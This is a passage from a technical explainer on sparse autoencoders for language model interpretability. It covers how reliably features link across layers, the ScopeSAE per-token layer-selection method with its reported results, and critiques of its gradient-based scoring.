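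Links between features become less reliable across many layers. In a preliminary check on 50 features from layer 17, a language model judged that the strongest match in the next layer represented the same concept 72% of the time, compared with 48% for the end-to-end SAE and 2% for random pairs. If each step independently had a 72% chance of keeping the concept, only 27% of features would still represent it after four steps. A researcher who follows the strongest link through many layers should therefore check the label again at each layer before clamping any features.

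Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, question the idea that a whole text has one relevant layer. For each token, they estimate how much the prediction depends on the residual stream at each candidate layer, using the gradient of the correct next token's log-probability $J$:

$$s_l = \nabla_{x_l} J \cdot x_l$$

Zeng and colleagues choose the layer with the highest score and train a single SAE on the vectors chosen this way. In Llama-3.2-1B, with layers 3 to 11 as candidates, replacing the chosen vector with its reconstruction lowered the model's loss by 0.20, while an ordinary SAE at layer 11 raised it by 0.10. They attribute the improvement to the SAE removing parts of the vector irrelevant to the prediction.

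Some of the improvement could come from how the layer to edit is chosen, because the score uses the correct next token. A fair check would use the model's own most likely token instead. The score also can't isolate a single layer's contribution, because it estimates the effect of deleting the whole stream at layer $l$, including everything that earlier layers wrote. A high score at layer 8 may therefore reflect a signal that layer 3 wrote and the next five layers only passed along.
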